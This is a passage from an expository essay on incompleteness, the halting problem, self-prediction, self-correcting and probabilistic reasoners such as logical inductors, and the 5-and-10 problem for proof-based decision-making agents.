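Suppose the agent can prove whether S gives a wrong answer about S′. If S does, the agent can work out S's answer and assert the opposite. If S does not, it must give no answer, since it can't give a correct one, and the agent can conclude that S′ never halts. Either way, the agent proves the correct answer to a question that S can't answer correctly.

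Charlesworth proved that an agent who can correctly prove certain facts about the correctness of the program S can also prove that S lacks the agent's ability to solve halting problems. S therefore can't be a program that gives the agent's answers. The agent's formal proofs about S must be correct, but all its other proofs may be wrong. The agent needs explicit proofs, since a correct guess about S′ would not be enough, but the theorem ignores how long the agent takes to find them.

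Among other things, the agent must prove, for *every* program, whether S gives a wrong answer about it. If S always answers "it halts", the agent would have to determine whether each program halts, which no program can do. A machine therefore fails Charlesworth's test even for this trivial S, for a reason unrelated to self-knowledge.

The proof, however, uses the agent's ability only in the case of S′, so a weaker requirement still yields a result about a machine that examines itself. If S gives the machine's own answers, the machine can't both correctly prove whether it errs about S′ and take the few simple steps from that proof to the right answer.

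Charlesworth has also proved a version of Gödel's disjunction that does not assume the reasoner is consistent. For any agent, either no program gives the same answers, or the agent fails to choose the true answer to some question about whether a program halts. If a program gave the same answers and they were always right, it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. This version concerns only the agent's answers, not its proofs. Charlesworth presents "it halts" and "it does not halt" together and requires a choice between them, so that an agent cannot succeed by agreeing to every sentence.

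His second alternative is much weaker than Gödel's, which was that no human proof could ever settle a certain sentence. His holds if the agent gives one wrong answer or fails to reply once, and the agent might even solve the same problem if the program had a different code number. Hardly anyone would claim that people could answer every such question correctly, so the theorem gives no reason to think that people are not machines.

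## Whether a reasoner can foresee its own conclusions

A reasoner that knows its own program may still not know what the program will do. The dam's builder could have the full text of its proof-search program and still be unable to tell whether the search will ever prove that a certain schedule is safe. It can run the search and wait, or look for a quicker way to find out.

### Will I ever prove A?

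A program that lists the theorems of a theory T will eventually print a sentence A if T proves it, but the fact that A has not yet been printed never shows that T doesn't prove it. If T is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, no program can correctly determine, for every sentence, whether T proves it.

The proof also uses the fact that every decidable set of numbers is *representable* in T. Cheng calls a set representable in T if, for some formula F(x), T proves F(n) for every n in the set and ¬F(n) for every n outside it. Decidable sets meet this condition because T can reproduce the calculation that decides them. Let F₀, F₁, F₂, … be all the formulas with one variable, and suppose that some program D decides which sentences T proves.

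1. Let S be the set of numbers n for which T does not prove Fₙ(n). D makes S decidable: write out Fₙ(n), run D on it and reverse the answer.
2. So some formula in the list, Fₖ, represents S.
3. If k is in S, T proves Fₖ(k), by line 2. But by the definition of S, T does not prove it.
4. If k is not in S, T proves ¬Fₖ(k), by line 2. By the definition of S it also proves Fₖ(k), so T is inconsistent.

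Both cases are impossible, so D does not exist. This limit need not apply to a reasoner with much weaker arithmetic. The arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete, so a program can decide whether a sentence A is a theorem by listing theorems until either A or ¬A appears.

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent T can't prove, of any sentence, that T will never prove it. An outside program can do better. For example, PA together with Con(PA) proves that PA will never prove 0=1. But an outside program that makes no mistakes will still fail to identify infinitely many of the sentences T never proves. If it missed only finitely many, one could add those by hand, run the program alongside a list of T's theorems, and so decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of T, which no program can do.

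### Incompleteness from the halting problem

Turing's result also gives a proof of incompleteness that does not use a sentence about its own provability. Suppose T is sound. If T settled every question of the form "Does program p halt?", a program could solve the halting problem by going through T's proofs until it found one that ends in "p halts" or "p never halts". No program solves the halting problem, so there is a p for which T proves neither. This p never halts, because if it did, T could prove that by calculating the run. So "p never halts" is true and T does not prove it.

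The argument should not need an assumption as strong as soundness. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018), whose appendix compares several versions of the proof, explains that a consistent but unsound theory T may prove that a program p halts when p actually runs forever. In T's models, p then halts after a non-standard number of steps, and the program that searches T's proofs gives a wrong answer.

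A more specific machine removes the difficulty. Pascal Michel's survey *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) describes a machine M that lists the theorems of T and stops if it finds the theorem "M never stops". Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that M exists. If T proved that M never stops, M would find the proof and stop. T could then also prove that M stops, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, M never stops, but T does not prove this.

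T might still prove the falsehood that M stops. A second instruction prevents this by making M enter a plain loop if it finds the theorem "M stops". T could then recognise the loop and prove that M never stops, again contradicting itself. With both instructions, T proves neither that M stops nor that M never stops, as long as T is consistent. M does the opposite of whatever T proves it will do, and an agent might likewise act against a proof about its own action.

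### A machine that searches set theory for a contradiction

Let ZF be the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. One can build a Turing machine that goes through all possible proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0=1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency. If ZF is also sound, it can't prove that the machine halts.

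The size of such a machine is usually measured by its number of states, each of which has one instruction for each symbol the machine can read. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known one that uses two symbols and starts on a blank tape has 215 states, a record Vladimir Reshetnikov set on 21 October 2026. Its program is therefore a table of 430 instructions.

The record for the fewest states has fallen a long way since May 2016, when Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson announced a machine with 7,910. Their machine tests a combinatorial statement by Harvey Friedman rather than searching for proofs. Friedman's argument that ZF can't prove the statement remains unpublished. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 states in the same month with a machine that tests consistency directly, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Shawn Ligocki warned that results up to that point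 might contain small bugs, since he knew of nobody who had formally verified any of them. Reshetnikov's machine comes with a formalisation for the proof assistant Rocq, written with the help of the AI system Claude.

Wade's machine searches an even weaker theory, which also lacks the axiom of regularity. Ligocki and House explain in their notes on these machines that one can translate any contradiction in ZFC into a contradiction in the weaker theory, so the machine still halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent.

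The smallest Turing machine whose halting ZF cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. The lower limit comes from *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), which proves whether each five-state machine halts. The fifth busy beaver number, BB(5), is the largest number of steps that any halting five-state machine takes. It is 47,176,870, so a five-state machine still running after that many steps will never halt. Aaronson has conjectured that ZF cannot settle the halting of some 20-state machine, and that PA cannot settle the halting of some 10-state machine.

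A small machine can be hard to analyse even if ZF can settle whether it halts. A 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 15-state machine halts only if a conjecture by Paul Erdős is false. Nobody has settled whether either machine halts or shown that ZF can't settle it.

Knowing a busy beaver number would reduce the question of whether a program ever halts to whether it halts within a time limit. Anyone who knew BB(215) could in principle run Reshetnikov's machine for that many steps and learn whether ZF is consistent. BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with the formal version: if some n-state machine halts exactly when T is inconsistent, then PA together with the true value of BB(n) proves that T is consistent. So ZF, if it is consistent, can't prove the value of BB(215). No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program could be used to solve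 the halting problem.

### Will I prove A within n steps?

Running the search for n steps shows whether it reaches A within those steps, and T can prove the result either way because n steps of a program are a finite calculation. If the search doesn't reach A in its first million steps, a consistent T can therefore prove this fact, but it can't prove that the search will never reach A.

Getting the answer sooner requires a shortcut, which some reasoners have. The program Direct, which lists the even numbers with the shortest proofs first, prints "2k is even" at step (k+1)(k+2)/2. It takes 125,751 steps to reach "1000 is even", but the formula gives that number with one multiplication and one division.

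No shortcut works for every reasoner. Suppose that a predictor P always answers correctly when given the text of a program, a sentence and a time limit. Choose a limit n and build a program called Contrary:

1. Contrary writes out the question "Will Contrary prove 2+2=4 within n steps?" and runs P on it.
2. If P outputs yes, Contrary does nothing for n steps.
3. If P outputs no, Contrary immediately prints a proof of 2+2=4.
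4. In either case, Contrary then lists the theorems of PA in the ordinary way.

P can't output yes, because Contrary would then do nothing until the time was up. So P outputs no. Contrary then finishes its proof of 2+2=4 at step p+c, where p is the number of steps P takes and c is the number Contrary takes for everything else up to that point. If p+c were no more than n, P would be wrong, so P must take more than n−c steps.

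The overhead c grows only with the number of digits in n. If n is a million and c is two thousand, P needs more than 998,000 steps. P can get the answer right by simulating Contrary for the full million steps, finding no proof of 2+2=4, and outputting no. By then it is too late for Contrary to make the prediction false. A predictor that is always right can therefore be faster than the program it predicts only by this small overhead.

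Contrary has the same theorem set as PA, so everything it proves is true if PA is sound. But it delays an easy theorem when P predicts that it will prove the theorem in time. A model that includes only the theorem set is the same for Contrary as for an easily predicted program that proves the same theorems.

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applies this kind of argument to decisions. He considers "deciders", programs that answer yes or no to a problem, and counts a failure to answer within the time limit as a no. Using a technique that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, he lists all deciders and problems in a table and defines a new decider that reverses the entries on the diagonal. If some general method could fill in every entry within the time limit, the new decider would also finish in time and have to disagree with itself. The method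 must therefore sometimes take longer than the deciders do. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a machine can compute the reversed diagonal in time proportional to the square of the limit.

### How hard it is to rule out a short contradiction

Logicians have studied one of these limited questions in detail, namely whether T has a proof of the contradiction 0=1 with at most n symbols. Con(T, n) is the sentence that no such proof exists, and Con(T) is the sentence that none exists for any n.

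A consistent T proves Con(T, n) for each n, since checking every possible proof of length up to n would show that none ends in a contradiction. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with n, as Freund and Pakhomov point out in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017). In 1979 Friedman asked whether T has much shorter proofs of these sentences, of length at most polynomial in n. He had already found a lower bound, which Pudlák states for a wide class of consistent theories in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016): there is some ε greater than 0 such that every proof of Con(T, n) in T has length at least n^ε.

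Pudlák's 1986 proofs for PA and standard set theory answered this question, and they have counterparts in every theory with finitely many axioms that can code finite sequences of its objects. A year later he brought the two bounds close together for proof systems with a rule that allows one to pass from "something has property F" to "c has property F", where c is a new name. In these systems the lower bound is proportional to n/(log n)², and for the theories with finitely many axioms the upper bound is proportional to n.

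| Way of proving Con(T, n) | Length of the proof |
|---|---|
| Check every candidate | exponential in n |
| Best proof in T, for PA, ZF and similar theories | at least n^ε, at most polynomial in n |
| Substitute n into Con(T), after adding Con(T) as an axiom | proportional to log n |

The lower bound comes from a sentence δₙ equivalent to "no proof of δₙ in T has length at most n". If δₙ had such a proof, T would also prove that this proof exists and so refute δₙ, which would make T inconsistent. So δₙ is true, and all its proofs are longer than n. Formalized in T, this reasoning gives a short derivation of δₙ from Con(T, m), for some m only polynomially larger than n. If Con(T, m) had too short a proof, δₙ would have a proof of length n or less. For the upper bound, Pudlák uses truth definitions for formulas of limited complexity, as Artemov's selector does.

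The last row of the table connects these bounds with Gödel's second theorem. Writing n takes only about log n digits, so Con(T, n) is a short sentence even when n is enormous. If T proved Con(T), it could prove Con(T, n) by substituting n into the general statement, and the length of that proof would grow only like log n. For large n this is less than the n^ε that Friedman's bound requires, so T cannot prove Con(T). It can still prove Con(T, n) for each n, but the proofs get longer as n grows.

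These proofs can be much shorter than the search. An exhaustive search takes exponentially many steps to check the proofs of length n, but T has a proof of polynomial length that none of them ends in 0=1. This is consistent with the argument about Contrary, which concerns a predictor that must work for every program.

A proof of Con(T, n) in T, like one of Con(T), gives a sceptic no reason to trust T. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), Chow imagines Ulphia, a sceptic who trusts only a system S weaker than PA. She wants to know whether it is worth searching for a contradiction in PA short enough for somebody to write down. A proof in S of Con(PA, n), with n near that limit, would show that it isn't. But Pudlák and others conjecture that such proofs grow faster than any polynomial in n. If so, any proof Ulphia could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof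 itself, and she would still have a reason to search.

Pudlák's version of the conjecture says that if T proves the consistency of S, then S has no polynomial-length proofs of the sentences Con(T, n). Proving this would be extremely difficult, because it would imply P ≠ NP, the famous unproved conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve.

The known bounds also give little information about particular numbers. If ε were 1/100, Friedman's bound for n = 10¹⁰⁰ would be only ten symbols. Friedman wrote in a 2017 post, *774: Goedel's Second: Proofs/2*, that since 1979 he had wanted actual figures for systems close to mathematical practice, and that progress on this was unclear.

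### Not knowing what one will decide

Lloyd believes that results about prediction explain why people feel that their decisions are open. A person usually doesn't know what she will decide until she has thought the matter through. Lloyd argues that we should expect this even if her brain is deterministic, because a deterministic program may have no quicker way to compute its own output than to run. Lloyd is right that her ignorance is therefore no evidence that her decision is undetermined.

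He overstates the theorem when he says it shows that a decider with a time limit takes longer to simulate her decision than to make it. The theorem concerns *general* methods of prediction, and even those have to be slow only in some cases. Direct is also a program with a time limit, yet a simple formula predicts its output almost at once. Applying the theorem to a particular human decision would require evidence that there is no such shortcut for predicting it.

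Lloyd's own example is a decision that could easily be predicted. For years he and his wife went to lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, but his wife already knew what he would order. He could have made the same prediction from the same evidence, so neither the halting problem nor the time-limited theorem explains why his choice felt open. Some people may not try to predict their own choices while they are deliberating.

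His wife's prediction held partly because she was not predicting someone like Contrary. A diner who hears a prediction of her order can choose something else out of spite. If the predictor says nothing and the diner can't work out the prediction herself, she can't deliberately defy it. The theorem also concerns the number of steps, not the time they take, so a predictor that takes more steps than the diner can still finish first on faster hardware. Lloyd accepts that a neuroscientist monitoring someone's brain might know her decision before she does.

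These results don't settle whether people have free will, and Lloyd doesn't claim they do. A compatibilist, who thinks free will can exist in a deterministic world, can regard this unpredictability as a central feature of free will. An incompatibilist, who thinks it can't, can use the same results to explain why people have the illusion of free will.

Lloyd ends with a test of whether someone is likely to believe she has free will. She asks herself whether she makes decisions, whether a computer could in principle simulate her reasoning, whether she can simulate her own behaviour at least in part, and whether she can predict her decisions beforehand. Lloyd expects people who answer yes to the first three questions and no to the last to believe they are free, and says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. Someone who gives four yeses would be lying if she claimed to foresee every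 decision she could ever face, but she might mean only that she can predict some of them, such as what she will have for lunch.

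## Whether a reasoner that corrects itself escapes the limits

The limits described so far apply to a reasoner that never withdraws a claim. Once T proves a sentence, that sentence stays in its theorem set. Mathematicians do withdraw claims, and Turing thought this mattered. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he remarked that several theorems come close to showing that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent, but that they leave open how much intelligence a machine may display without that expectation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wrote that people give too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased at a machine's mistakes.

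In a 1972 note, Gödel objected instead that Turing had overlooked the mind's constant development. He argued that people understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and that they keep acquiring new ones. A mind may have finitely many distinguishable states at each stage, but Gödel thought the number might grow without limit. He admitted that nobody understood this development well enough to describe it as a definite procedure. Pavlovic and Pavlovic, in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, read the later Gödel as agreeing that people can complete theories step by step by adding axioms.

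### Counting only what the reasoner keeps

In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold published adjoining papers on programs that may change their answers. Such a program can assert a sentence, withdraw it and assert it again. Its *final set* consists of the sentences that it asserts at some point and never withdraws afterwards.

A program's final set, the sentences it asserts and never withdraws, need not be computably enumerable. Savelyev (2020), in *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems*, describes an example. At stage n, the program runs the first n programs for n steps each. It asserts "p never halts" for each program p that is still running, and withdraws that sentence if p has stopped. It eventually withdraws every false assertion and keeps every true one, so its final set contains exactly the true sentences of the form "p never halts". No program can list that set, because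 another program can list the programs that do halt, and the two lists together would solve the halting problem.

Gödel's theorems, in the form stated earlier, concern computably enumerable sets of theorems, so they don't apply directly to final sets. The example also affects the dispute over mechanism. Krajewski argued that if a machine could imitate how the mind works, a machine could list what the mind proves. That holds for everything the mind ever asserts, including its mistakes. But if K contains only what the mind asserts in the end, K may not be computably enumerable even if the mind is a program. In that case, even if Lucas proved that no machine lists K, he would not have shown that mathematicians are not machines. Savelyev raises a related worry about Gödel's disjunction, that idealising a mathematician may introduce non-computability.

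The question "Am I consistent?" also becomes easy in one sense. Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, describes a program that starts by answering that T is consistent, then goes through the proofs in T and changes its answer if it finds a contradiction. It changes its answer at most once, and the answer it settles on is correct. But it starts with the same answer for every theory, so an answer of "consistent" shows only that the program has found no contradiction so far.

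### Theories that settle every question

In the 1970s, Roberto Magari introduced *dialectical systems* to model how a mathematician, or a community of mathematicians, chooses axioms by trial and error. *Trial and error mathematics* (Amidei, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) studies these systems and two later variants.

Applied to PA, the procedure works as follows. Put all arithmetical sentences in a list A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on.

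1. Accept the sentences provisionally, one after another, while deriving consequences from them together with PA.
2. If a contradiction turns up, find the shortest initial part of the list whose accepted sentences produce it.
3. Drop the last sentence in that part, and propose all the later ones afresh.

The procedure can drop A₀ at most once and A₁ at most twice, because it restores A₁ only if it drops A₀. In general, it can drop Aₖ at most 2ᵏ times, so it eventually keeps or drops each sentence for good. It ends up keeping a sentence exactly when that sentence is consistent with PA and the earlier sentences it ends up keeping.

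If PA is consistent, the final set is consistent and *complete*, meaning that it contains either A or ¬A for every sentence A. No consistent formal system containing PA can be complete, but a program can arrive at such a set by revising which sentences it accepts.

Much less revision can be enough to reach a consistent, complete theory. Salehi and Seraji (2015), in *Gödel-Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non-Recursively Enumerable Theories*, prove that some such theory containing Robinson arithmetic has a set of axioms whose non-members a program can list. A reasoner could start by accepting every sentence as an axiom and reach this theory just by withdrawing axioms.

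The final set can be complete and still contain false sentences. Suppose that PA is sound and that ¬Con(PA) comes before Con(PA) in the list, with nothing before them that decides between them. The procedure accepts ¬Con(PA) and never finds a contradiction, because PA doesn't refute that sentence. It then drops Con(PA) when it reaches it. If the two sentences were in the opposite order, the procedure would keep Con(PA), so the order of the list determines which one ends up in the final set.

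Amidei and colleagues compare this with theories of belief revision, in which an agent gives up whichever belief has the least explanatory value. A dialectical system instead drops the last sentence in the conflicting part of the list, so an early falsehood can remain indefinitely if it is consistent with the sentences before it.

The later variants can replace a sentence with a revised version. One of them can do this even when the problem is less serious than a contradiction. This comes closer to the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics, in which people repeatedly refine conjectures and definitions in response to counterexamples. Another variant, which always replaces a sentence that leads to a contradiction, can reach a completion of PA that the other two kinds of system can't. Amidei and colleagues admit that the model is much too abstract to describe mathematical discovery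 as Lakatos did. They are mainly interested in which sets the systems can produce.

### Experimental logics

Robert Jeroslow proved that a consistent reasoner of this kind always misses a truth. *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories* (Jeroslow, 1975) introduced a more general model, the *experimental logic*, in which both the axioms and the rules of reasoning may change. *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* (Hájek, 1977) defines it as any mechanically checkable relation between times and sentences, read as "the logic accepts A at time t". A sentence is *recurring* if the logic accepts it infinitely often, and *stable* if the logic accepts it at all but finitely many times. The logic is *convergent* if every recurring sentence is stable, so that it never alternates forever between accepting a sentence and not accepting it. The sets of stable sentences of convergent logics are exactly the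 Δ⁰₂ sets, those for which a program can answer every membership question correctly after revising its answer finitely many times.

**Jeroslow's theorem.** If the final set of a convergent experimental logic is consistent, contains PA and includes all its logical consequences, then it lacks some true universal sentence of arithmetic.

Godziszewski gives a proof that can be simplified. The diagonalization lemma gives a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to the statement that the logic accepts D only finitely often.

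- Suppose the logic doesn't keep D. Since it converges, there is a time t after which it never accepts D. "The logic never accepts D after time t" is then a true universal sentence. It implies D, so the logic can't keep it without keeping D.
- Suppose the logic keeps D. Then there is a time t after which it always accepts D. "The logic always accepts D after time t" is a true universal sentence. It implies that the logic accepts D infinitely often, and therefore that D is false. The logic can't keep this sentence as well as D without being inconsistent.

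In the second case, the reasoner has settled on D for good but never settles on the true statement that it has done so since time t.

The theorem also implies that a complete final set contains a false sentence. Since the set lacks some true universal sentence, it must contain that sentence's negation. The reasoner therefore ends up asserting that some number has a mechanically checkable property when no number has it. This happens regardless of the order in which it considers the sentences.

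Hájek generalised Jeroslow's result to more complicated theories. Salehi and Seraji point out that these results show only that a theory fails to prove some truths, not that it leaves a question undecided. Hájek's theorems that do show a question is left undecided need stronger assumptions than consistency.

An experimental logic can, however, prove its own consistency. One example is Feferman's system in Visser's presentation, which crosses out some of its proofs if it finds a contradiction.

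Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σ_n-definable theories*, construct examples that are also complete. In the simplest case, the theory is consistent, complete and contains PA, and a program can reach it by trial and error. Under a suitable description of its axioms, it proves its own consistency. By Jeroslow's theorem, it also has a false theorem about whole numbers. The reasoner is right that it is consistent, but that is little evidence that its other assertions are true.

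Kaså (2017), in *Truth and Proof in the Long Run*, considers how provability "in the long run" bears on mechanism and on whether a reasoner can know that it is consistent. Proving consistency in the long run is weaker than proving it once and for all, because the reasoner may have withdrawn the claim many times and may not know that it has stopped withdrawing it.

### A reasoner that goes back and forth

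Jeroslow's theorem requires that, for every sentence, the reasoner eventually stops changing whether it asserts it. Suppose instead that a reasoner accepts the axioms of PA and asserts each universal sentence of arithmetic until it finds a counterexample. It also asserts whatever it has derived from its current assertions, and withdraws a conclusion when every proof it has found for it uses a premise it no longer asserts.

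If PA is sound, this reasoner keeps every true universal sentence, including Con(PA), and everything that follows from them. By Jeroslow's theorem it can't be convergent, so it must alternate forever between asserting and withdrawing some sentence. Each time it refutes a conjecture that supported this sentence, it later derives the sentence again from another false conjecture it hasn't yet refuted.

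Godziszewski concludes from Jeroslow's work that undecidable sentences are not algorithmically learnable, and offers this to explain why people find them hard. But a program can learn the set of true universal sentences with one change of mind per sentence, by the method just described. It can also learn which of those sentences PA leaves undecided, by withdrawing any sentence that PA turns out to prove or refute. No program can settle on the correct answer, for every sentence, about whether it follows from the true universal sentences together with PA. This is a limit on learning a whole theory and doesn't explain why any single undecidable sentence should be hard.

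### Savelyev's theorem

Savelyev's incompleteness theorem covers reasoners that go back and forth as well as those that converge. It makes three assumptions about the reasoner:

- Some Turing machine has the same final set as the reasoner. Savelyev calls such a reasoner *stably computable*.
- The final set contains Robinson arithmetic.
- The final set is *stably 1-consistent*. It is consistent, and if it proves that some number has a property that Robinson arithmetic can check for each number, it doesn't also prove of each particular number that it lacks the property.

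One can then use the machine's text to construct a sentence S that the final set doesn't prove. To show that the final set doesn't refute S either, Savelyev assumes *stable 2-consistency*, which extends the third condition to properties that a universal sentence expresses. If the final set contains PA, it also doesn't prove that the machine is stably 1-consistent.

The argument is easiest to follow for a reasoner whose final assertions are all true. Let Z be a program that takes the text of any program p. At each moment, Z outputs yes if the reasoner currently asserts "p, given its own text, never settles on yes", and no otherwise. Let S be the sentence "Z, given its own text, never settles on yes". If the reasoner kept S, Z would settle on yes when given its own text, and S would be false. So the reasoner doesn't keep S, which means Z never settles on yes when given its own text, and S is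 true.

Replacing truth with 1-consistency takes more work. T can verify by a finite calculation that it has a proof, but a reasoner can't verify in this way that it will never withdraw an assertion. Savelyev handles this by enlarging the reasoner so that it also asserts universal sentences until it finds counterexamples to them. If the original reasoner is stably 1-consistent, the enlarged reasoner is still consistent, and the argument can use its additional knowledge.

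The theorem therefore applies to the reasoner that goes back and forth. This reasoner keeps every true universal sentence, but it can't prove its own stable 1-consistency, which is a more complicated statement than a universal sentence.

In 2016, Chao and Seraji published a version of the second incompleteness theorem for systems that are not computably enumerable. Savelyev, whose version came later, knew of no earlier one. In the simplest case of Chao and Seraji's theorem, if a program can produce a theory's axioms by trial and error, and the theory contains PA and is 1-consistent, then the theory can't prove its own 1-consistency. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) credits Makoto Kikuchi and Taishi Kurahashi with finding a similar theorem independently. Savelyev's version adds an explicit construction of the unprovable sentence from the machine's text.

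Savelyev applies the theorem to humanity's mathematical output, treating a sentence as asserted when most people who judge it agree. Human knowledge seems to converge on the truth, and Savelyev finds it inconceivable that this output is not stably 1-consistent. If it is, either the brain contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, or humanity will never settle some true arithmetical sentence. Savelyev therefore considers it untenable to avoid Gödel's theorem by giving up soundness, as Turing suggested.

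Savelyev is right that making and correcting mistakes doesn't remove every limit. But past convergence is limited evidence that humanity would converge if it worked forever, and 1-consistency is a strong assumption about an endless future. Turing was also replying to people who thought Gödel's theorem made machines inferior to minds. If human mathematics is stably computable, Savelyev's theorem limits people and machines alike, so Turing's reply still stands.

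### Betting on unproved sentences

A reasoner can give a sentence a probability and change that probability as it learns more, instead of asserting the sentence and later withdrawing it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program, called a *logical inductor*, that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a language such as PA's. It receives a growing list of theorems of T and updates its probabilities every day, setting them like prices in a market.

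A share in the sentence A is worth one dollar if A is true and nothing if A is false. If the price of A is 50 cents on day n, the reasoner considers A 50 per cent likely and will buy or sell shares at that price. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader who uses a polynomial-time strategy and risks only a limited amount of money can earn unlimited profits by trading at these prices.

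This forces the prices to reflect patterns before proofs are available. Suppose T proves infinitely many sentences that an efficient program can pick out in advance, and the inductor keeps pricing them at 60 cents. A trader can buy a share, wait for T to prove the sentence, collect 40 cents profit and repeat. An inductor that meets the criterion must therefore learn to price such sentences close to one dollar, even if finding their proofs takes far longer than recognising the sentences.

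The market can't rely on proofs alone to settle bets, because some sentences are never proved or disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market paying out only on proofs would measure provability. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A share in an undecidable sentence can therefore keep some value for ever, and the prices of A and ¬A add to one dollar in the limit.

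**Consistency up to a given length.** Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and suppose that T is consistent. The probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the sentence "no proof of 0=1 in T has at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n increases. T eventually proves each of these sentences, though it may take a very long time, so a trader could make unlimited profits by buying them if their probabilities stayed well below 1. The inductor's confidence comes from T's record, much as people's confidence in ZFC does. It would be just as confident about an inconsistent theory whose shortest contradiction was still far too long for the inductor to have found.

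If T is sound, the inductor's probability for the general sentence Con(T) approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If the limit were 1, the price of ¬Con(T) would fall towards zero. A trader could then spend 50 cents on shares in ¬Con(T) when they cost a cent, 25 cents when they cost a hundredth of a cent, and so on. She would never risk more than a dollar, but the number of shares she held would grow without limit. T never refutes ¬Con(T), so there would always be a permitted assignment in which all her shares pay out. The criterion counts this as unlimited profit and forbids it. A similar argument about shares in Con(T) shows that the limit can't be 0.

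The inductor becomes nearly certain that T has no proof of a contradiction up to any length it can compute, but it keeps some doubt about whether T is consistent. If T is sound, then it is consistent, but no amount of evidence from T's theorems will remove the inductor's doubt.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that an inductor learns to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later give A a probability above 90 per cent, it already gives A a probability of about 90 per cent or more. This resembles the reflection principle □A → A, but it concerns probabilities and holds only approximately, though the approximation improves over time. It is a weaker form of the trust that the dam's builder could not have in its successor.

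The approximation matters because an inductor can also consider paradoxical sentences about its own prices, such as "Today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is clearly below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it, and if the price is clearly above, they should sell. Each day has its own version of the sentence, and the price of that day's version approaches 50 cents over time. The inductor can know its own prices with increasing accuracy, but not precisely enough to determine which side of 50 cents this one is on. Its trust in its later self likewise has to allow for a small margin around 90 per cent.

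### Not knowing which assertions are final

A reasoner that corrects itself would be more useful if it could mark the assertions it will never withdraw. Suppose a mechanical reasoner sometimes does this and never marks one wrongly. Running it lists the marked assertions, so they form a computably enumerable set. If the set of all the assertions it never withdraws is not computably enumerable, it must leave some of them unmarked. The marked assertions and their consequences are the theorems of a formal system. If that system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, both of Gödel's theorems apply to it unchanged.

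Some decisions are known to be final. When the program for the halting problem withdraws "p never halts", it has detected that p stopped and will never assert the sentence again. But while p is running, the program generally can't determine whether its assertion is true, and so whether it will have to withdraw it. A limit on the number of changes doesn't solve this problem. For example, knowing that a dialectical system can drop A₁₀ at most 1,024 times doesn't reveal whether the third time was the last.

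Logical inductors have the same problem. If T is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, no program can calculate, for every sentence, a day from which the sentence's probability stays within 0.25 of its limit. If one could, a second program could compute the probability on that day and output yes if it was above 0.5 and no otherwise. It would output yes for every theorem of T and no for every sentence T refutes. The diagonal argument that shows no program can decide which sentences are theorems also rules out this second program.

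A mathematician can often accept having to withdraw an assertion, because she can publish a correction. But the dam's controller may have to act on today's assertion that a schedule is safe, and withdrawing it tomorrow won't recover water that has already been released.

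## What happens when an agent acts on the proofs it finds

The dam's controller acts on proofs of Safe(a), a statement about a schedule and a valley. If T is sound, every schedule the controller carries out is safe, whichever proofs it finds first. An agent trying to choose the best of several actions needs to prove what follows from each one, including those it won't take. The statements it proves are about the agent itself, and even a true one can lead it to a bad choice.

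### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take only one of two notes, worth five and ten dollars, and wants as much money as possible. It has the full text of its own program and of the program that pays it. For each action, it searches for a proof in PA of a sentence of the form "if I take this action, I get u dollars". Once it has found a proof for each action, it takes the action with the larger u. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) credits this design to Vladimir Slepnev, who used it to make updateless decision theory (UDT) precise.

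Five stands for "the agent takes the five" and Ten for "the agent takes the ten". PA can prove Five → pay=5 and Ten → pay=10 from the code of the paying program alone. If the agent finds these proofs, it takes the ten.

But in ordinary logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. If the agent takes the five, Ten is false, so "if I take the ten, I get nothing" (Ten → pay=0) is true. Suppose the agent finds a proof of this sentence before it finds one of Ten → pay=10. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the five, which makes the sentence true. Decision theorists call this the *5-and-10 problem* and call such a proof *spurious*.

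So far this shows only that the story is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA really does contain the spurious proof for some agents. Take an agent that tests the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and keeps the first one for which PA proves the conditional. It tests 5 first for the five and 0 first for the ten. To avoid questions about how long it searches, let it consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. PA can then reason as follows:

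1. Suppose □Five, that is, PA proves that the agent takes the five.
2. The agent can't take both notes, so □¬Ten.
3. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so □(Ten → pay=0).
4. The agent tests 0 first for the ten, so it keeps 0.
5. It tests 5 first for the five, and PA proves Five → pay=5, so it keeps 5.
6. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five.

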